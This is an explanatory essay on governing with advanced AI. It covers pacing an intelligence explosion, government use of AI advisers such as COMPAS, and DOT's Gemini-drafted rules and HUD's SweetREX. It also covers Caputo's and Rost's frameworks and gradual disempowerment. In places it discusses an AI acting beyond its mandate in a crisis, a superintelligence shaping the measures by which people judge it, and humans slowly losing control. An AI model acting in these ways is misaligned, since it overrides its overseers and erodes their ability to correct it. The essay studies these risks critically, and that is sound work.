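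A speed limit has to be tied to something measurable. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent is for work that Claude "leads", which is not quite the same thing. If companies had to slow down once the figure passed 50 percent, each would have a reason to underreport it, so the outside evaluators would have to agree on a definition and check the figures themselves.

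On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that with Claude he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, the proof has passed important computer checks, and Scientific American reported that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid.

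NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) reports that two days later Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded with a post titled "Superintelligence is arriving". He wrote that AI will probably automate AI research, because such research is far less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, and said nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

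Wang also criticised what he called lazy thinking in the industry, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is to make it safe. People who would leave other problems to later AI make a similar assumption, that alignment is the one task people must do themselves. But Wang did not explain which decisions people should keep, or how an AI company should change course. People could also lose influence gradually, without anyone deciding to hand it over.

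According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang said that Zuckerberg had asked all AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI with AI. This split would be easier to check than how much research is led by AI. But if a company used 10 percent of its computing power for self-improvement, that amount would still double whenever its total computing power doubled.

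Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, went much further and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

On 2 December, Mowshowitz criticised Amodei's plan on similar grounds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei argues that Anthropic can lead a "race to the top" by adopting safer practices that competitors then copy to attract staff and customers. He says that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence, but concedes that it also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz accepts that good practices spread this way, but thinks that even Anthropic's are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, the race to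 the top is a bad trade, because it brings superintelligence closer without making it safe.

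## The cases compared, and the institutions each arrangement needs

Companies and governments still have to decide whether to slow AI down, however good the advice they get. The table compares that case with the other seven. Its column on AI's contribution includes help that AI does not yet give.

| Case | Main obstacle | What AI supplies or could supply | What remains | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
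| Disease | Missing knowledge, then the cost of trials | Better drugs and perhaps shorter trials | Proof in patients, approval, money for delivery | Companies, regulators, health ministries, donors |
| Climate change | Conflicting interests between countries | Cheaper clean technology | Closing old plants, building grids, paying for carbon removal | National governments and energy companies |
| City water supply | Weak implementation | Engineering, billing and staffing plans | Money, and authority over powerful users | National and city leaders, donors |
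| Procurement in Albania | Weak implementation, through corruption | Consistent scoring and fraud warnings | Honest criteria, investigations, checks on delivery | Officials, and whoever controls the software |
| Political disagreement | Conflicting values | Statements that opponents can both endorse | A choice among real options | Councils, legislatures and voters |
| Taxes and AGI's gains | Conflicting values, inability to commit | Forecasts of how people respond to a tax | Choosing the goal and keeping the promise | Legislatures and voters |
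| Planning and bargaining by AI agents | Missing knowledge that people hold privately | Faster analysis and cheaper deals | Assigning rights and enforcing contracts | Legislatures and courts, then the agents' owners |
| Problems of advanced AI | Inability to commit | Alignment research and advice | Agreement on pace and on sharing power | Governments and AI companies |

AI is most promising for disease, where nearly everyone wants the same result and a trial can show whether a drug works. Returns to intelligence are high there, by Amodei's measure. Planners and negotiators also lack knowledge, but the people who have it may gain by hiding it, so a more intelligent system cannot simply work it out. In the tax and mediation cases, people could agree on every fact and still want different things. An invention helps most when it reduces the number of people who have to agree, as cheap solar panels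 did. It helps least when one body must act for everyone, as with a water network.

The people who decide are often part of the obstacle. The army that refused to pay for water in Phnom Penh belonged to the state, prosecutors are investigating the agency that runs Albania's AI minister, and the companies that may have to slow down are profiting from speed. These people will get better advice early, but they can ignore it.

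How much of a decision people can safely hand over to AI depends partly on whether outsiders can measure the result and whether anyone can undo a mistake. A water utility can let AI schedule pipe repairs, because residents notice dry taps and the utility can change the schedule next week. But nobody can recall mosquitoes carrying a gene drive after their release. A tax schedule is easier to change, but people disagree about what counts as a good result.

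### When AI advises and people decide

Governments already use AI mostly as an adviser. In 2023 the US government listed more than 1,000 uses of AI in its departments and agencies. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) found that most of them produced or simplified data, made predictions or supported decisions. None involved AI agents that carried out varied, complex tasks alone.

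Limiting a program to giving advice is not enough to keep people in charge. Some American judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that COMPAS could inform a sentence but not determine it, and required warnings about the program's limits. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) recounts that the developer kept its method a trade secret and that the court could not force the company to disclose it. Researchers later found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. Judges still made the decisions, but they had no good way to check the program's advice.

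Officials therefore need advice from more than one source, in a form they can compare. A finance ministry could give systems from several companies the same question and data, and ask each what evidence would change its answer. It should also vary the wording, because Hall found that small changes in a proposal could reverse an AI agent's advice on how to vote. If the systems were trained on the same material, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may share mistakes, as three economists taught by one professor might. If only one system reviews a ministry's plan, someone outside that ministry should choose the system.

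Institutions outside the government also need access to good advice. If only a prime minister's office can use the best systems, it will produce more persuasive arguments than the opposition, auditors and courts that are supposed to question it. A small town negotiating with a large developer has the same problem. Public bodies could buy access jointly, and a parliament could give each party the same budget for AI advice and let each choose its own supplier.

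A public record would show the advice and what officials did with it. Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes the Trump administration, has sued for records of how federal agencies use AI to cut regulations. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the group is especially troubled by the use of AI to summarise public comments on a rule that would make some civil servants easier to dismiss. An outsider would need the original comments and the instructions the AI received to check such a summary.

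The record should include rejected advice, or a minister could ask the same question ten times and publish only the convenient answer. The record should also include the questions, since a leading question can produce the desired reply. Officials need some confidentiality while they consider their options, so a government could publish the record after a delay, as central banks do with their minutes. The rules would have to cover private accounts too, or officials would use those to ask awkward questions.

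Correct advice has no effect unless someone acts on it. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used AI to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it identified did not exist, yet the department responded late and inconsistently because it had no procedure for following up the warnings. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that before public bodies start using a system, they decide who is accountable, how the daily work will change, what training staff need and who can override the AI. Xavier draws this list from earlier research and has not tested it, but it directly addresses the tax department's failure.

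An institution may lack time as well as staff. If an AI system predicts at noon that a bank will fail overnight, a committee that doesn't meet until later in the week can't act on the prediction in time. A legislature can prepare for such cases by authorizing a named official to take measures that expire after a few days unless the committee renews them.

### When AI decides within limits

Legislatures already give power to bodies that know more than they do. The US Congress cannot set every safety standard for aircraft, so it created expert agencies. Those agencies may serve their own interests or those of the industries they regulate, and neither Congress nor the courts fully understand their work. Administrative law is meant to control such agencies. Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, draws five lessons from it for delegating decisions to AI.

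*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) is about the governance of AI itself. For example, an AI system could propose when a company must test a new model for dangerous abilities, and an accountable person could accept or reject the proposal. The system could also divide a budget for safety testing, with human approval for large changes. But the paper's lessons also apply to other kinds of regulation, and the US Department of Transportation (DOT) offers a real example.

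In January 2026 ProPublica reported that DOT planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini, citing the department's records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter had told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, "We want good enough." He said a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes. Within 30 days of the initial idea, he wanted a complete draft ready for review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which checks rules for the White House. The usual process can take months or years.

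DOT had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. ProPublica did not name the rule, which was still unpublished at the time. The department has since also begun using AI at a later stage of the process, when it reviews public comments. In August, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reported that, according to DOT's plans for AI, the department uses AI agents to sort comments by category and detect whether they are favourable.

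DOT remains legally responsible for its rules, so Gemini's role is formally advisory. But whoever writes the first draft of a long regulation settles hundreds of details, and a hurried reviewer may question only a few. In practice, the department is therefore delegating part of the decision to Gemini, and Caputo's lessons apply.

#### Competence and control

Caputo's first lesson is that Congress and the courts lose the benefit of an expert agency if they interfere with every technical choice, but risk letting it pursue its own aims if they never interfere. The balance can change. From 1984 American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024 because it decided that this gave agencies too much freedom.

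At DOT, control has weakened as delegation has grown. The department lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees between President Trump's return to office and ProPublica's report. More than 100 of them were attorneys, and the department needs attorneys to check the drafts.

#### Limits on what the AI may decide

Under American law, when Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a requirement the Supreme Court set out in 1928. For questions of great economic or political importance, Congress must also make the delegation especially clear. Caputo suggests that people should similarly keep some decisions for themselves, such as setting critical risk thresholds, or closely supervise an AI that makes them.

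An AI can't tell from "good enough" what a rule should achieve. A better limit would depend on the type of work. Gemini might update references to other laws or put an old rule into plain language, and an official could approve these changes in batches. People would set safety standards for aircraft and gas pipelines after seeing the evidence for several options. The updates are much safer to delegate because an official can check a reference in seconds and correct it easily.

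#### Reasons and procedure

A judge who cannot tell whether a safety standard is right can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice. In 1981 DOT's road safety agency cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled against the agency, partly because the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags.

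An agency must also give its real reasons for a rule, and may not invent better ones afterwards. If officials choose a rule for one reason and Gemini writes a more respectable justification, the department breaks this requirement. If both the rule and the reasons come from Gemini, officials have to examine the reasons and adopt them. Judges read the preamble to a regulation closely because that is where the agency explains its decision, yet one employee recalled the DOT presenter saying that most of what goes into preambles was "word salad".

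Lee cites Hans van Oostrom, head of an AI centre at the University of Florida, who says that people generally cannot understand how current AI systems reach their conclusions. Caputo is more hopeful because researchers are learning to inspect the inside of AI models and monitor the reasoning that models write out before answering. He thinks these methods could eventually reveal more about an AI's reasons than courts can learn about an official's. Bullock and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how faithfully the written reasoning reflects what the model does.

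#### Public participation

Before an American agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and consider comments from the public. People affected by a rule may know things the agency does not. In 1977 a court refused to enforce a federal rule on heating smoked fish because the agency had not disclosed the research behind it or answered a producer's objection that the treatment would make whitefish impossible to sell.

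If 10,000 people send the same letter of support and one mechanic explains why a new brake will fail in the cold, DOT must address the mechanic's point. Sorting comments by whether they are favourable is a poor way to find such an objection. AI could help by finding every factual claim and grouping the duplicates. Officials would then read the original text of each distinct objection and a random sample of the comments the AI marked as unimportant.

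The process could lose its purpose if AI handled every stage. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the administration's plans, describes a tool that could identify regulations to abolish, write the proposals, analyse the comments and draft the final rules. Agencies could choose whether to require human approval. Companies can also use AI to write their comments. Justin Ubert, a DOT official, predicted at a technology conference that people would eventually only monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

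#### Reliance on expertise

Caputo's last lesson warns against refusing all delegation. A Congress that did the work of every agency would have no time to represent voters. He also expects AI to help solve some of the problems it creates. Slow regulation also harms people. If a rule would prevent 50 deaths a year, finishing it two years earlier could save about 100 people.

But DOT's demonstration was weak evidence of expertise. Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation was missing. Mike Horton, who had led the department's work on AI, compared the plan to leaving rulemaking to a high school intern. Models have improved since then, so DOT should test them again. It could give current models the evidence behind old rules, have them write new drafts, and ask experienced staff to compare the drafts with the originals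 without knowing which are which. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that agencies should try the tools, with plenty of scepticism.

Caputo calls his framework preliminary and notes that the Supreme Court is changing much of the law behind it. Xavier suggests adding triggers, set in advance, that would automatically suspend an AI system. Courts cannot supply these. For DOT, one trigger could be a draft that cites a nonexistent law. The department would then stop using the system for new rules until it had found the cause and checked earlier drafts for the same fault.

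### When AI decides without effective human review

An AI system could also make decisions that nobody can check, even if an official still signs them. Supporters can point to real advantages. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to outperform human officials in speed, cost and quality. It could also treat similar cases alike, whereas two officials often decide them differently, and the same official may do so on different days.

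Better AI might correct the unfairness of older automation. The US tax authority uses simple software to start audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are easy to check by fixed rules. This subjects Black single mothers to a disproportionate number of audits. A more capable system could account for unusual circumstances and examine the complicated returns of rich people.

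Human review can also make a good system worse. For example, reviewers who check 1,000 decisions might correct 60 percent of the AI's errors but overturn 2 percent of its correct decisions.

| | The AI makes 50 errors | The AI makes 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewers miss | 20 | 4 |
| Correct decisions they overturn | 19 | 20 |
| Total errors after review | 39 | 24 |

Review helps when the AI makes 50 errors but does harm when the AI makes 10. So as AI improves, a government that counts only errors will have more and more reason to remove the reviewers.

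It could instead review only the decisions that people appeal. If 100 people appeal and 8 of the 10 errors are in their cases, the same reviewers correct about 5 errors and add about 2, so the total falls from 10 to about 7. The example also counts every error equally, although wrongly taking a child from a family does far more harm than sending a tax refund late.

Consistency has a similar drawback. A biased model can harm people across the whole country at once, especially if many agencies rely on it, whereas a prejudiced official harms only the people whose cases he handles. Perfect enforcement can also make a tolerable law oppressive. Bullock and colleagues give the example of drivers who roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction. This is illegal, but police often ignore it. When Tesla's driving software did the same, the US road safety regulator made the company recall it.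 If machines punished every driver who did this, the legislature would have to reconsider laws that work only because officials sometimes don't enforce them.

#### Rulers whom nobody can understand

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, raises a deeper objection. He argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Citizens may know less than a central banker, but they can follow an explanation or hire economists who can. A superintelligence might reason in ways that no person could follow.

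Rost imagines a superintelligence with power over one area, such as checking treaty compliance. People can legally override it and must renew its authority regularly. He assumes that it tries to do its job, and then applies six tests.

| Test | What it asks | Rost's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do people have reason to accept its authority? | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can somebody demand an explanation and impose a penalty? | Depends on technical progress |
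| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where smaller bodies cannot? | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | Does society keep working if it breaks down? | Fails; better design might help |

Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's standard of non-domination, a servant whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. Even a perfectly kind AI ruler would therefore dominate people who had no effective means of resisting it.

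Rost adds that the safeguards would fail together. If a central bank explains its thinking badly, a legislature can still question its governor and change its leadership. These checks all depend on overseers who can judge the bank's performance. If nobody can judge an AI's performance, its explanations mean little, and the legislature does not know what to ask and has no sound basis for replacing the system.

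He distinguishes reasoning that people cannot understand from reasoning that is kept secret. COMPAS was hard to question because a company hid its method, and disclosure would have solved much of the problem. Better tools for inspecting AI may likewise reveal reasoning that is now hidden, but they would not help if people could see every step and still not understand it.

The best answer to Rost is that AI rule could produce better results. People take medicines they do not understand because they trust the evidence that the medicines work. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and people can judge this from its record. Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI rule, but replies that a superintelligence could influence the measures by which people judge it, and might be the only one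 able to tell whether those measures still reflect what people value.

The reply is convincing for some decisions and much less so for others. Residents do not need to understand the AI that manages a water system to tell whether the system runs all day. They cannot check in the same way whether an AI has divided the country's income fairly, because they would first have to agree on what fair means. Rost himself suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can assess outcomes, and using several systems that check one another. Using several systems might reduce the danger of a single failure, if they do not share the same faults.

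One could object that Rost chose tests from democratic theory and so made AI rule certain to fail them. He answers that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely pass the test of accountability. This shows the tests can distinguish among human institutions. Someone who cares only about results would still reject the tests of legitimacy and non-domination.

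#### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues worry about the balance between the state and society. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where the state is strong enough to enforce laws and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Otherwise a country ends up with a despotic state or hardly any state.

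AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to analyse every camera feed and payment, punish every offence and find opponents before they organised. If companies and private groups had much better AI than the government, they could hide their activities and offer services it could not match. Citizens might then see no reason to obey the government.

AI that decides without review makes the despotic outcome easier to reach, because a government run by people needs many of them to cooperate. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can leak an illegal order. If AI systems replace them, whoever controls the systems needs far fewer willing helpers. The same systems could also help a weak state collect taxes and deliver services fairly, so AI does not always threaten liberty. Bullock and colleagues want human oversight, stronger privacy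 technology and new ways for citizens to take part, so that society gains power along with the state.

#### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a dictator or a rebellious AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. As in the intelligence curse, that dependence weakens when AI replaces people. Each replacement may make sense by itself, because the AI is cheaper or better and competitors are adopting it too.

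Kulveit and co-authors add that losses in one area weaken people's defences in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence elections, and the resulting laws could make it easier to replace more workers.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen inside governments. In this scenario, officials spend their time on visible crises and neglect slower dangers. Human discussion then looks like a delay, so agencies bypass it. The experts who might have objected leave, and after some years nobody has the knowledge to question the AI. People still vote, but they mostly approve recommendations they cannot evaluate.

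In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Rights to contest decisions and rules that protect attention for important problems delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it. These figures come from his own model of institutions, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. To preserve human skill, he would require people to deliberate on some important decisions even when AI could decide faster, and would give long-term work a budget that cannot be used for crises.

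American courts deferred to agencies' readings of the law for 40 years and then took the power back, which gives some reason to hope that a long delegation to AI could also be reversed. But judges had kept interpreting laws in other cases during that time, so they still had the skill. A tax office that had left every assessment to AI for 40 years might have nobody who remembered how to make one.

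### Appeals, liability and reversal

The three arrangements give different answers when a decision turns out to be wrong.

| | AI advises | AI decides within limits | AI decides without effective review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can appeal? | Anyone who could challenge the official's decision today | The people affected, to a human body that can overturn the AI | Perhaps the same people, but nobody can judge their case independently |
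| Who is liable? | The official's agency | The agency that uses the AI, which may recover money from the supplier | The state or the owner on paper, though no person made the decision |
| How can people reverse it? | The official decides again | The agency suspends the system, returns to staff and reopens similar cases | Somebody first has to rebuild the staff and knowledge |
| What leads to the next arrangement? | Officials approve advice without checking it | Legislators widen the limits, or reviewers cannot keep up | No further step; the difficulty is getting back |

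The right to appeal has to reflect what is at stake. In a 1976 case about disability benefits, the US Supreme Court weighed the importance of the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the cost of more procedure. By that reasoning, an AI might settle a parking fine at once and let the driver appeal afterwards, but a family at risk of losing a child should get a hearing before anyone acts. The appeal body also needs the original evidence and the authority to order a new decision. If it only asks the same AI to look again, the AI will probably repeat the error.

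Liability is simplest if the public agency that uses the AI must always answer to the person harmed. Xavier argues that governments cannot pass public responsibility to suppliers. The agency can still sue a supplier whose software was faulty, but a pensioner who has lost her income should not have to work out which company was at fault. Albania has not settled who must answer to people harmed by its AI minister. A fine may deter an agency or a company, but Bullock and colleagues point out that nobody can punish an AI as they would a person.

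Reversal has to deal with past decisions as well as future ones. If an agency finds that its system misread one kind of medical certificate, it must find everyone who submitted one, including those who never appealed. The agency also needs staff who can do the work while the system is off. It could test whether they still can by running one office without AI for a week each year, much as hospitals test their emergency generators, though this would cost money and slow the office down.

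### When review becomes a formality

An arrangement can change without a new law. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) tested an AI tool called SweetREX that suggested which regulations to abolish. According to documents described by FedScoop, a news site on government technology, HUD treated each proposed cut as the default. Employees had to give reasons in a spreadsheet if they disagreed, but not if they agreed.

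The default matters because people have limited time. *FAR from the APA*, on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, reports that the tool reviewed more than 1,000 sections of HUD's regulations. An employee who had to check 100 proposals in a 40-hour week would have 24 minutes for each, less than many people need to read a complicated regulation and the law behind it. FedScoop's source could not tell whether HUD had written or abolished any rule because of the tool.

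The employees could find errors when they looked. One who took part said that the AI had misread the text and wrongly claimed in a couple of places that a regulation went beyond the law, according to The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how many errors went unnoticed.

Other recent evidence suggests that a reviewer's knowledge matters a great deal. The scientists who rejected the AI's work in Kirgis and colleagues' study had posed the research questions themselves. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, who had no such advantage, could hardly spot the AI's inaccurate claims. Neither study tested officials who review AI decisions every day, and the first covered only two projects. But together they suggest that an agency would be less protected against AI errors if it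 replaced its experts with general staff.

A low rate of objections does not show whether review works. A reviewer who approves 99 percent of decisions may be checking an excellent AI or may have stopped reading. An agency can find out by secretly adding decisions with known errors, as airports sometimes add an image of a weapon to a screener's X-ray display. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the agency should reduce their workload or admit that the AI is making the decisions.

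Even good reviewers may not stop an AI's authority from growing. Rost describes three ways this could happen. A legislature that sees good results in one area may vote to add another. In a crisis, an AI may act beyond its mandate, and politicians may approve this afterwards because it worked. The boundaries between areas are also vague, and one could reasonably argue that a system that manages traffic needs to influence housing. He suggests a different remedy for each: constitutional limits that are hard to change, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes over boundaries.

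A legislature could also make each grant of authority expire. The Romans gave a dictator full power in an emergency for no more than six months. The time limit worked while other Romans could enforce it. An expiry date for an AI's authority likewise depends on having enough trained people to take over if the legislature votes against renewal.
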